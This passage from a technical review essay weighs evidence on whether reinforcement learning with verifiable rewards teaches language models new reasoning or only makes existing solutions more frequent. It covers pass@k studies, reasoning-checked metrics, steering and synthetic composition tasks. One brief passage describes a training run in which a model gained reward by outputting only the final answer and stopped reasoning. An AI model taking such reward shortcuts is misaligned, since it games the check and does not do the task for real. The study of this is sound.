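If all four hold, reinforcement learning changes how often a model finds a solution but adds no new ones.

What counts as elicitation under the first premise depends on k, the number of attempts the base model gets at each problem. At k = 256, raising the success rate on a problem from 1% to 90% would usually count as elicitation, even though the base model would be nearly useless on that problem to a user who can't check the answers. The definition is reasonable for studying where an ability comes from, but it doesn't measure practical value.

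The third premise holds approximately, but two models with equal totals may solve different problems, since training could add ten solutions and lose ten others. Yue and colleagues therefore list which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 consecutive problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. One of those 20 was a problem the original model had not solved, though a single exception could easily be chance.

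In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning, when it always chose its most probable next token, but solved afterwards. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 23.5% of them with one random sample, 91% with 16, and all 29 within 64. So none of these fixes required a solution that the base model couldn't already produce. Harder problems are a more demanding test, because a model trained on so much mathematics could probably already do grade-school arithmetic.

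One piece of evidence for the fourth premise is a test of perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. Yue and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning each write 16 solutions to two AIME 2024 problems. Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the solutions the base model was most likely to write. This suggests that training had not taught the model to write kinds of solutions that were new to the base model.

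But two problems are a small sample, and perplexity averages over all the tokens, so it can hide a rare but decisive step. Suppose the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a million. That token raises the solution's perplexity by only about 1.4%, yet the model would need around a million attempts to produce it. Low perplexity shows that most of the solution was already likely under the base model, which would also be true if reinforcement learning had taught it one new step.

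A comparison with distillation strengthens the argument. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started as Qwen2.5-Math-7B and learned to imitate long solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's at every k. So the test can detect an expanded range of solutions, and the flat results for RLVR don't simply mean that the base model had already reached the maximum score. But a teacher's solutions carry far more information than rewards do. These RLVR runs taught the model less than imitation did, though a longer or better-designed run might teach it more.

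Trained models may lose to base models at large k because their answers are less varied, and a model that writes similar answers every time gains less from repeated attempts. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model improved slightly but still fell short of the base model. Sampling 32 rollouts per problem during training instead of eight also helped a little. Less varied answers therefore explain part of the gap, but training also seems to make some correct solutions rarer.

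### Lucky guesses on AIME

The second premise is weakest on AIME, where a program that guesses whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random has about a 64% chance of hitting a given answer in 1,024 attempts. On a 30-problem exam, it would get about 19 answers right, as many as the trained Qwen2.5-7B. A model that can narrow the answer to 100 candidates and guesses among them has a 47% chance of hitting it in 64 attempts and is almost certain to hit it in 1,024. High pass@k on AIME is therefore poor evidence of reasoning unless someone reads the solutions.

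Yue and colleagues recognised the issue and took two precautions. They removed problems that Qwen2.5-7B could sometimes answer without writing out any reasoning, which left only 18 of the 30 AIME problems. Then they read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%.

| Test | Model | Hard problems solved and clearly judged | With at least one sound solution |
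|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Base | 25 | 24 |
| GSM8K | Trained | 25 | 23 |
| AIME 2024, filtered | Base | 6 | 5 |
| AIME 2024, filtered | Trained | 6 | 4 |

Most of these rare successes were genuine, and the base model did no worse than the trained one, but the AIME sample is tiny. Base models also catch up with trained ones on programming problems, where guessing is less likely to work because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. Guessing therefore can't explain the programming results, though it may exaggerate how well base models do on AIME.

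### Requiring correct reasoning as well

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached a different conclusion by changing the measure. Their CoT-Pass@K ("CoT" stands for chain of thought) is calculated like pass@k, but counts an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the DAPO-trained model made from it, for K up to 1,024. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so they had an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judge each one several times.

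The base model caught up when measured by ordinary pass@k, as in the earlier study, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead by CoT-Pass@K at every K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was especially large on the 2025 exam, which the base model can't have seen in training. The difference was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC because the base model soon found sound solutions too. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

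Errors by the judge could have shrunk the gap or helped produce it. If the judge sometimes accepts flawed reasoning, a large number of attempts would mostly help the model that makes more lucky guesses, which would shrink the gap. Suppose 5% of the base model's 1,024 samples reach the right answer by flawed reasoning and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of those. The base model then has about a 40% chance of credit for a problem it never properly solved. A greater worry is that the judge might reject sound solutions from the base model because they skip steps or are badly laid out. The researchers checked some of the hardest cases by hand, and the gap remained whether they required one favourable verdict, a majority or all of them.

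The result is good evidence that the trained model can reliably write sound solutions to some AIME problems that the base model rarely or never solves soundly in 1,024 attempts. It covers only one pair of models and two exams of 30 problems each. The hand-checked solutions from the smaller Qwen model are somewhat at odds with it, but there were too few of them to contradict it.

Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Let p be the share of rollouts with correct reasoning, and let α and β be the chances of a correct answer after correct and incorrect reasoning. If α is greater than β and the group of rollouts is large, the average advantages are

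correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ

incorrect reasoning: −p(α − β) ÷ σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, these come to about +1.46 and −0.36, so training favours sound reasoning even though the checker never looks at it.

The theorem doesn't settle whether the reasoning is new, because it describes how training strengthens correct reasoning that the model already samples. If p is zero, there is nothing to strengthen. The timing of the improvement also fits elicitation. When the researchers repeated the DAPO training, CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 rose within the first 20 steps, which is early for a model to have learned much new mathematics.

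The condition that α exceeds β also does not always hold. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a training run on one hard geometry problem in which the model earned a reward by writing just the answer, 40, and learned from this to stop reasoning. Over 58 steps, its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its MATH-500 score fell from 65.0% to 48.4%.

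### Longer training and harder problems

Yue and colleagues tested the RLVR models publicly available in early 2025, most of them trained on one subject. Liu, Diao and colleagues published the main reply, *ProRL* (2025), and claimed in its title that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the limits of reasoning. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL researchers suspected that earlier runs had stayed within one domain and stopped before the model had really begun to explore. They found new patterns of reasoning after longer training but acknowledged some decline in pass@k. The team that trained the AceReason-Nemotron models on mathematics and code reported statistically significant gains in pass@k up to k = 1,024, with a lasting gap on recent programming problems.

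More steps alone are evidently not enough, since pass@256 fell as GRPO continued on Omni-MATH. But when Du and colleagues continued training the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when they ignored the answer format. That is a single-attempt score, though, so the extra training may have made existing solutions more frequent. The published percentages would also fit a test of only 120 problems, in which case the gain is 13 problems.

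One obstacle to learning harder problems is that GRPO gets no reward signal from a group in which every rollout fails. Cai and colleagues calculate the chance that a group of G rollouts contains both successes and failures:

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

where p is the success rate. If a model fails a problem 256 times in a row, its success rate is probably below 1.2%. Even at 1.2%, a group of eight rollouts has only about a 9% chance of containing a success. Standard RLVR therefore spends most of its updates on problems that the model can already solve fairly often.

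Choosing harder problems doesn't fix this. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of ten problems that it had failed in all eight initial attempts. The model mastered seven and never solved the other three. Its MATH-500 score was 64.0% before training and ranged from 48.0% to 71.4% after training on each of the seven. Training can therefore take a model from hardly ever solving a problem to nearly always solving it, but whether this improves its reasoning on other problems depends on how it found the answer.

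Cai and colleagues designed a curriculum that helps the model over the first step. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the problems near the limit of its ability. They fine-tuned it on a stronger model's worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, then ran GRPO on problems within a chosen range of difficulty. They did this with five models and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500.

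| Starting model | Problems unsolved in 256 attempts, before | After | Newly solved | Newly unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86 | 38 | 53 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 39 | 15 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71 | 44 | 29 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 170 | 101 | 90 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 161 | 128 | 39 | 6 |

The curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by an average of 0.5 points, with gains in seven of the 15 combinations of model and test and losses in six. The curriculum also made 226 of 538 unsolved problems solvable within 256 attempts, which counts as new ability under the first premise of the elicitation argument.

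These gains are harder to credit to reinforcement learning. Training on the teacher's solutions is distillation, which was already known to expand a model's range. Although there were only twenty solutions, a few good examples can change how a model approaches a whole class of problems. The comparison did not include a model trained on the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, which could have separated the two effects.

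Some of the starting scores also look much too low. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved 9.2% of MATH-500 with one attempt, but 36.8% in Shao and colleagues' tests. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved 15.2%, although Wen and colleagues trusted the same model to judge solutions to AIME problems. Poor answer extraction or cut-off answers could explain such scores, and training could then raise even pass@256 by fixing those faults. The curriculum study also gives two single-attempt scores for its trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, 63.9% in one table and 46.1% in another. The large number of newly solved problems is promising, but the experiment should be repeated with a better baseline.

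### Reaching the same scores without reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning only makes good solutions more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model should achieve much the same. Karan and Du tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) by resampling the base model's text, guided by the model's own probabilities, without any training. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), Bangera and Gupta describe the resulting performance as comparable to RLVR's.

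This can work because the sampler gives even more weight to the solutions that were already more likely. Suppose a model is twice as likely to write one complete solution as another. If the sampler raises both probabilities to the fourth power and rescales them, the odds become 16 to 1. The sampler has no information about which solution is right, so it improves the score if correct solutions were usually the more likely ones and lowers it if a common mistake was more likely.

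Matching a score this way is good evidence that the base model could already do those tasks, but it doesn't show that the trained model uses the same solutions. It also takes extra computation on every question, whereas training is done once.

Another substitute is steering, in which researchers add a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) argue from such experiments that base models can reason and that later training teaches them when to do it. Bangera and Gupta report that Venhoff's team found the relevant patterns already present in the internal activity of base models.

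Du and colleagues describe in more detail what steering does and does not recover. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features that people can try to interpret, on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and about 12 later checkpoints together, so that each feature meant the same thing in all of them. Then they took the features that reinforcement learning had strengthened and added them to the model as it was before that training.

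| Measure | Before training | With steering | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Any answer in the required format | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

The researchers estimate that steering recovers around 80% of the gain from training. But most of that gain came from learning the answer format, since both steering and training changed accuracy much less when the researchers ignored format. They also found a small set of features that the model needed for arithmetic, since removing them sharply lowered its accuracy. Adding them to the untrained model, however, recovered only a small part of the gain. Steering is therefore convincing evidence that the model could already format its answers correctly, but much weaker evidence about its reasoning.

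A third approach is to see how little of the network has to change. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes several findings of this kind. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning changed only about 20% of a model's parameters. Yuchen and colleagues (2026) traced more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning to the simplest component of the change in each weight matrix, known as a rank-1 update. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, such an update needs 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

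A change this small can't hold a large body of new mathematical knowledge, which counts in favour of elicitation. It could still hold a useful new procedure, because 8,192 numbers in each of a few hundred matrices add up to more than a million. Yuchen and colleagues also extracted the update from a model after ordinary training, and describing a change compactly afterwards is easier than finding it by training so few numbers.

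### Changes inside the model during training

Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line to each parameter's values over the course of reinforcement learning. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation that the line explains. R² was mostly above 0.7 in 13 set-ups with different models, algorithms and data, compared with around 0.4 for supervised fine-tuning of one of the models. Extending the lines from early checkpoints predicted later models well enough to match ordinary training with about a sixth of the resources.

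Their explanation fits the elicitation view. Rewards are so noisy that most of their effects cancel, leaving a steady push towards whatever successful answers have in common. The researchers prove that, in a simplified model that stays close to its starting point, updates nearly always point in the same direction, the average direction that makes the base model's own correct answers more likely. Such training would mostly strengthen what the model already did well.

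However, a model could follow a straight path and still gradually acquire a new ability. The proof also assumes that the changes are small, which already makes a surprise unlikely. The value of 0.7 is less extreme than it sounds, because a line fitted to a pure random walk explains a little over 40% of its variation on average.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports evidence that reinforcement learning teaches models new behaviours. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder on 29 checkpoints of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and found 13 features that had almost no association with reasoning at the start of training and a clear one by the end. They concluded that RLVR had built the corresponding behaviours from scratch.

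The researchers' names for four of the features make this doubtful. One responds to the phrase that introduces a boxed final answer, one to headings such as "Identify the condition", one to "we can write", and one to words such as "test" and "using". A base model trained on a lot of mathematics can surely write all of these. The researchers picked the 13 features out of 24,576 because those 13 rose. They had also trained the autoencoder on the final checkpoint, so it was bound to describe that model best. A feature can also become more closely associated with reasoning without being new. Du and colleagues used an autoencoder that covered the starting model too, and found substantial change in only about ten features, mostly ones for layout and arithmetic symbols. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

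Bangera and Gupta looked for improvement in the more specific ability to recognise mistakes. They used 13 checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, from step 200 to step 2,600 of its RLVR training. They planted errors in correct solutions to GSM8K problems, for instance by adding 3 to a number, and trained simple classifiers to detect the errors from the model's internal activity. A score of 0.5 means a classifier did no better than chance, and a score of 1 means it was always right. When the error was an added 3, the scores stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at every checkpoint, with no clear trend.

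A classifier could tell early checkpoints from late ones at the final answer with a score of 0.93, which shows that the method could detect change. At the intermediate steps, it did little better than chance. The researchers conclude that RLVR changed the model's output but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

This evidence is careful, but the model's single-attempt score rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain. The series also starts at step 200, so it would miss most of the internal change if that happens in the first 50 steps, as it did in the Qwen model. Pass@256 rose too, from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta take these high figures as proof that the base model already had the knowledge. The rise points slightly against this, but it amounts to only about three of the 128 problems they sampled, so it is weak evidence for either side.

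### Proofs of open problems

In 2026, AI models proved mathematical results that had been open for years. The models could not have recalled these proofs, as they might have recalled solutions to MATH-500 problems, because no proofs had been published. They also could not have guessed them, as a model can guess an AIME answer, because every step of a proof has to be right.

The proofs still don't show which stage of training supplied the skill. A model may have learned all the techniques it needed from published mathematics in pre-training, with reinforcement learning making it more likely to combine them and keep going. It may equally have learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. Systems that work on open problems can also make many attempts and discard the failures. This amounts to pass@k with a very large k, where base models should do unusually well if the elicitation view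 is right.

To find out, a developer would have to test the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning on the same problem, with the same tools and number of attempts. A failure would not prove that the base model lacked the solution, because it might be unable to use the tools or keep to a long task. It would be fairer to train the base model in those two skills alone before the test, using problems that require no advanced mathematics.

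## Synthetic tasks with known prior knowledge

When only the company that built a base model knows its training data, other researchers can't easily tell whether the model already had a solution. They can avoid this problem by inventing a task and controlling what the model learns about it before reinforcement learning. If the trained model can then do something the earlier data didn't cover, the gain must come from reinforcement learning. Invented tasks also avoid leaked test problems, and researchers can design them so that the answers are too varied to guess.

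Experiments differ in how fully they control the model's prior knowledge. Some researchers train a small model from scratch, so they know everything it has seen. Others teach an existing model invented facts or functions, but remain uncertain about the rest of its knowledge.

### Room to improve and the edge of competence

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* describes models trained from scratch on generated word problems. Each problem begins as a graph of quantities that depend on one another, and the problem's difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve it. A two-operation problem might say that a zoo has three lions, twice as many zebras as lions and four more monkeys than zebras, then ask for the number of monkeys (3 × 2 = 6, and 6 + 4 = 10). The same graph can produce a story about teachers and schools, so the researchers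 can vary the setting and the number of operations separately.

The models had 100 million parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens of problems with two to ten operations. The researchers then ran GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. A program compared every step of a solution with the graph and gave credit only if all the steps and the final answer were right.

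| Test problems | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations | Solves nearly all within 128 attempts | pass@1 rises, pass@128 does not |
| 11–14 operations | Solves some within 128 attempts | pass@128 rises if training used 11–14 operations |
| 15–20 operations | Solves almost none | pass@128 rises if training used 11–14 operations |

The largest gain in pass@128 was 42%. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning adds real ability under two conditions. Pre-training must have left room for improvement on the task, and the training problems must lie at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. The second condition is expected with GRPO, which needs both successes and failures to learn from.

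The researchers think this reconciles the two sides of the dispute. Yue and colleagues found that base models catch up with trained ones on mathematics and programming, which pre-training covers heavily. Studies that found new abilities mostly used unfamiliar tasks.

The explanation is plausible, but the small models don't fully support it. They already solved nearly every problem with up to ten operations within 128 attempts, so pass@128 could hardly have risen whatever reinforcement learning taught them. Yue and colleagues' base model, by contrast, left about 31% of the Omni-MATH test problems unsolved after 256 attempts. It had plenty of room to improve, yet RLVR didn't meaningfully reduce that share. If the explanation is right, the training problems must not have been at the edge of what the model could solve.

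### How much exposure a new setting needs

In a second experiment, the pre-training data included problems with up to 20 operations in one setting, but only two-operation problems in another. The researchers varied how common the second setting was. They then ran reinforcement learning on an equal mixture of both settings, with up to 20 operations in each.

When the second setting made up none or 0.1% of the pre-training data, the models did not learn to solve its harder problems. At 1%, they learned to solve even problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%. If the shares refer to tokens, 1% is still 100 million tokens, which is small only relative to the rest of the data. Half of the reinforcement learning problems came from the second setting, so although the researchers call the result transfer, they measured how much a model has to know about a setting before reinforcement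 learning in that setting can work.

They also compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning, using problems with 11–14 operations for both. A combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Giving reinforcement learning a fifth of the computation produced the best single-attempt scores on problems with 11–14 operations, while a larger share worked better on those with 15–20.

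### Combining remembered and supplied facts

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can combine two skills that a model has learned separately. The skills are recalling facts from training and using facts in the prompt. They generated biographies of invented people, then asked questions that need both skills, such as what the business partner of a company's new chief editor does for a living. The prompt names the editor, but the model has to remember who the editor's partner is.

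They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B by imitation, either on each skill separately or directly on the combined questions:

| Supervised training | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with an unfamiliar relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

Direct training gave much higher scores on familiar kinds of question but the lower score on unfamiliar relations. (An appendix puts that last score at 7.8%, which would make the drop even steeper.)

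The researchers then gave several versions of the model the same reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions. The version that had learned both skills nearly doubled its scores. Versions that had learned only one of the skills improved much less. Two others, which had instead trained on a small number of combined questions, enough to match the first version's starting score, hardly improved. Their starting scores were therefore a poor guide to how much reinforcement learning would improve them.

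After reinforcement learning, the version trained on separate skills stayed well ahead of its starting point even at 512 attempts per question. The model trained directly on combined questions lost its lead over its starting point by about 32 attempts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning builds a combined skill if the model already has both parts, and otherwise only amplifies what the model already does.

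The model's mistakes also changed. On questions it got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning, its first error moved from an average of 18.5% of the way through the chain to 71.8%. That error was usually in using the prompt before reinforcement learning and in recalling a fact afterwards.

However, the model with both skills could already answer 24% to 35% of the combined questions in one attempt. It sometimes combined the skills without help, so reinforcement learning had many successes to strengthen. The gap at 512 attempts is good evidence that training extended the range of questions the model could answer, but not that the model couldn't combine the skills beforehand.

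### Composing functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, more cleanly separated learning individual skills from learning to combine them. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the definitions and had it write worked solutions. After keeping the correct solutions and deleting the definitions from the prompts, they trained the model on these examples, so it had to memorise what each function does.

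Suppose g moves the first letter of a string to the end and f reverses the string. To find f(g("stone")), the model applies g to get "tones", then f to get "senot". Applying them in the wrong order gives "notse". A model may compute each function perfectly on its own and still fail because it applies them in the wrong order or stops after one step.

In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names. The researchers compared three kinds of training and tested the model on functions that it had learned in the first stage but that the second stage had left out.

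| Second stage | One function | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | About 90% | Below 25% | Near zero | Near zero |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | Not given | 64% | 27–30% | About 15% |
| Imitating its own correct answers on pairs | Not given | 15% | At most 2.6% | Not given |

Before reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, the model solved about 5% of problems with three functions and 1% of those with four. It improved on these longer problems even though training never included more than two functions, which suggests that it had learned something general about nesting.

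The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. A model that had learned the individual steps of Countdown, but had been trained to combine steps only on strings, scored 35% on Countdown problems at the third level of difficulty. This is transfer in the strict sense, although the researchers had prepared the model for both tasks.

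The researchers knew what the model had learned about the functions, but not what else it had learned. Llama's pre-training data almost certainly contained a great deal of code with nested function calls. Reinforcement learning may therefore have taught the model to compose functions, or it may have led the model to handle the invented functions the way it already handled functions in code. Training a model from scratch on text without nested calls would help separate these explanations.

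Training on single skills alone also fell short in mathematics. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning often brought models above 69% on isolated skills, but that the gains seldom carried over to problems requiring two skills. Yuan and colleagues point out that this training gave the models no incentive to combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the single skills, but that training on single skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

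### When no attempt succeeds

If a model knows every part but never produces a complete solution, rewarding complete solutions gives it nothing to learn from. Qu (2026) created this situation in *Primitives and Paths* with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134.

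Qu trained three small models until they performed each of the two operations almost perfectly, then tested them on mixed sequences of two to four operations. Qu also trained some versions on 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed sequences before reinforcement learning. The results after GRPO are averages over three runs.

| Model | Mixed examples | pass@1 before | pass@64 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 after |
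|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6% | 7.3% | 31.1% | 32.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | None | 0% | 0% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Without mixed examples, neither Qwen model learned anything from reinforcement learning, even though both had mastered the two parts. A hundred mixed examples were enough to produce some successes, and GRPO then raised the score by 27 to 39 points.

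Gemma is probably not an exception, even though it went from no successes in 9,600 attempts at the test problems to solving almost half of them. Qu found that before GRPO began, it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough to get training started. A model can therefore score zero on a test set and still produce some successes for training to reward.

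Models may not need to know how to perform each operation alone before GRPO can improve their scores on mixed sequences. Qu taught some models only the first operation, then showed them 300 mixed sequences. They still scored about zero on the second operation alone, yet GRPO raised their scores on mixed sequences to between 17% and 40%. They had evidently learned to use the second operation inside a sequence. Qu concedes that measuring separate skills has not yet proved more informative than counting complete solutions.

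*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar result with chains of calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped only when the earlier supervised data included chains of two. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because their Llama model could already solve some nested problems before reinforcement learning, so its rollouts on pairs must have included successes.

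Even when some attempts succeed, they may strengthen the wrong method. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse a simplified model that chooses one known operation at each step. Whether training favours an operation at a given step depends on the ratio

ρ = P(correct answer | the model chooses the operation) ÷ P(correct answer | it chooses another)

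Training makes the choice more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. Suppose the right first step leads to a correct answer 4% of the time, and other first steps do so 1% of the time by luck. Then ρ is 4, and training makes the right first step more likely. If the model is so poor at the later steps that the right first step leads to a correct answer only 0.5% of the time, ρ falls to 0.5, and training makes that step less likely.

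The researchers prove that if the correct steps keep a sufficient advantage, training finds the whole sequence in a number of rounds that grows with the square of its length. Their proof assumes that the model keeps sampling until it gets a correct answer, so it does not cover the problem that stopped Qu's Qwen models.

### From zero to every problem

Partial credit can sometimes get a model past that obstacle. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DELTA, a collection of generated programming problems, some of them based on the 2010 browser game Manufactoria. In the game, the player builds a factory that accepts or rejects robots according to the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for these factories and explained the rules in the prompt. Because the language was new, no model's pre-training data could have contained solutions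 written in it.

In one family of problems, the factory must accept tapes containing a given pattern of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems and solved none, so its average success rate was probably below about 0.02%. After reinforcement learning on 742 other problems from the same family, it solved all 100 test problems.

The model learned nothing from the ordinary reward, which was 1 for a program that passed every test case and 0 otherwise. The researchers then rewarded the share of test cases passed. That score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, but the model still produced almost no complete solutions. When they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward at this point, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

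Sun and colleagues call the rise grokking and suggest that the model discovered the key strategy at that moment. But under GRPO, a gradual gain in skill can also produce a sudden rise, because each improvement gives the next training step more to learn from. Each step used 48 problems with 16 rollouts each. At a success rate of 0.1%, fewer than one of the 48 problems would have a successful rollout on average. At 1%, about seven would, and at 10%, about 39.

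Several other aids had mixed effects. Reusing earlier successful solutions made the rise happen sooner but slowed later improvement. Showing the model its failed test cases also made the rise happen sooner, but made training less stable. Practice on an easier family could replace partial credit only if that family was closely related to the target family. Problems about matching colour patterns prepared the model for the target family, while equally difficult problems about reading colours as binary numbers did not. In a harder family, partial credit never produced a complete solution.

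The researchers tested transfer with a different task, in which the model writes programs that predict where a bouncing object will be at a given time. They trained the model on basic problems from six families, such as rotating containers and gravity.

| Test problems | Programs correct after training |
|---|---|
| Basic, as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Below 10% |
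| New combinations of trained features | 60–70% |
| Special starting conditions with perfectly periodic motion | Near zero |

The model combined familiar features well but largely failed when the same features became much harder or when the motion required a different kind of solution. Sun and colleagues suggest that combinations are easier in programming than in mathematics because joining two existing modules in a program often requires no new idea.

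The colour-pattern result is strong evidence of learning by the usual standard, since the model went from no successes in many attempts to solving every test problem. Partial credit gave the model information that a right-or-wrong reward does not, but it never gave the model a solution.

### New skill or sharper parts

More reliable steps can make a whole problem solvable, even if the model learns no new way to combine the steps. If training raises the success rate on each of five independent steps from 60% to 90%, the success rate on the whole problem rises from 7.8% to 59%.

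At 7.8%, the starting model would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts, so most researchers would describe the gain as elicitation. With 20 steps, however, the same improvement raises the success rate from 0.004% to 12%. The starting model then has only about a 0.5% chance of succeeding in 128 attempts, so the gain looks like a new ability, even though only the length of the problem changed.

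In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on single operations in four invented algebras, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations. In one algebra, the model adds two groups of letters by their positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and returning to A after Z, so A, C, Z plus B, B, C gives B, D, B.

Training raised the success rate to at least one in eight on 22.6% of the test problems that a base model had failed 128 times. The average rate on those problems was about 60%. Success on whole problems correlated with the product of the success rates on their steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. Wang and colleagues count this amplification of existing skills as new ability. But the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had previously mastered.

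Comparing a model's performance on whole problems with its performance on their parts can show when getting better at the parts doesn't explain a gain from reinforcement learning. If the model reliably solves the parts but usually fails the whole problem, it has trouble combining them.

| Experiment | Separate parts | Product of the parts | Combined task before reinforcement learning on it | After |
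|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, two functions | About 90% each | 81% | Below 25% | 64% |
| Cheng and colleagues, familiar chains | 94% and 99% | 93% | 35% | Nearly doubled |
| Qu, Qwen3-1.7B with 100 mixed examples | 100% each | 100% | 6.4% | 45.2% |

The comparison is rough, especially for the biographies, where the questions that test separate skills already take several steps. Still, the models had little room to improve on the separate skills, so most of the improvement must have come from combining them. Whether that counts as learning again depends on the starting point, because all three models could occasionally combine the skills before this training.

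In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown puzzles. They removed from the training set every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C, such as 8/4 + 3, along with all four-number extensions of that form. The model still learned to solve such puzzles. The base model could already write expressions of this form, but even with 512 times the training budget it very rarely produced them for the puzzles that needed them, so training had taught it when to use them.

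*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) offers the best evidence against attributing all of reinforcement learning's gains to more reliable individual steps. The researchers trained a model from scratch to simplify strings of symbols one rewriting rule at a time, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The single rewrites became more reliable first. Later, the model began to combine several rewrites into one valid step and reused these combined steps on new problems. It solved held-out problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with many more samples. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate its own successes, it produced many invalid shortcuts and soon stopped improving.

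### Small models and invented tasks

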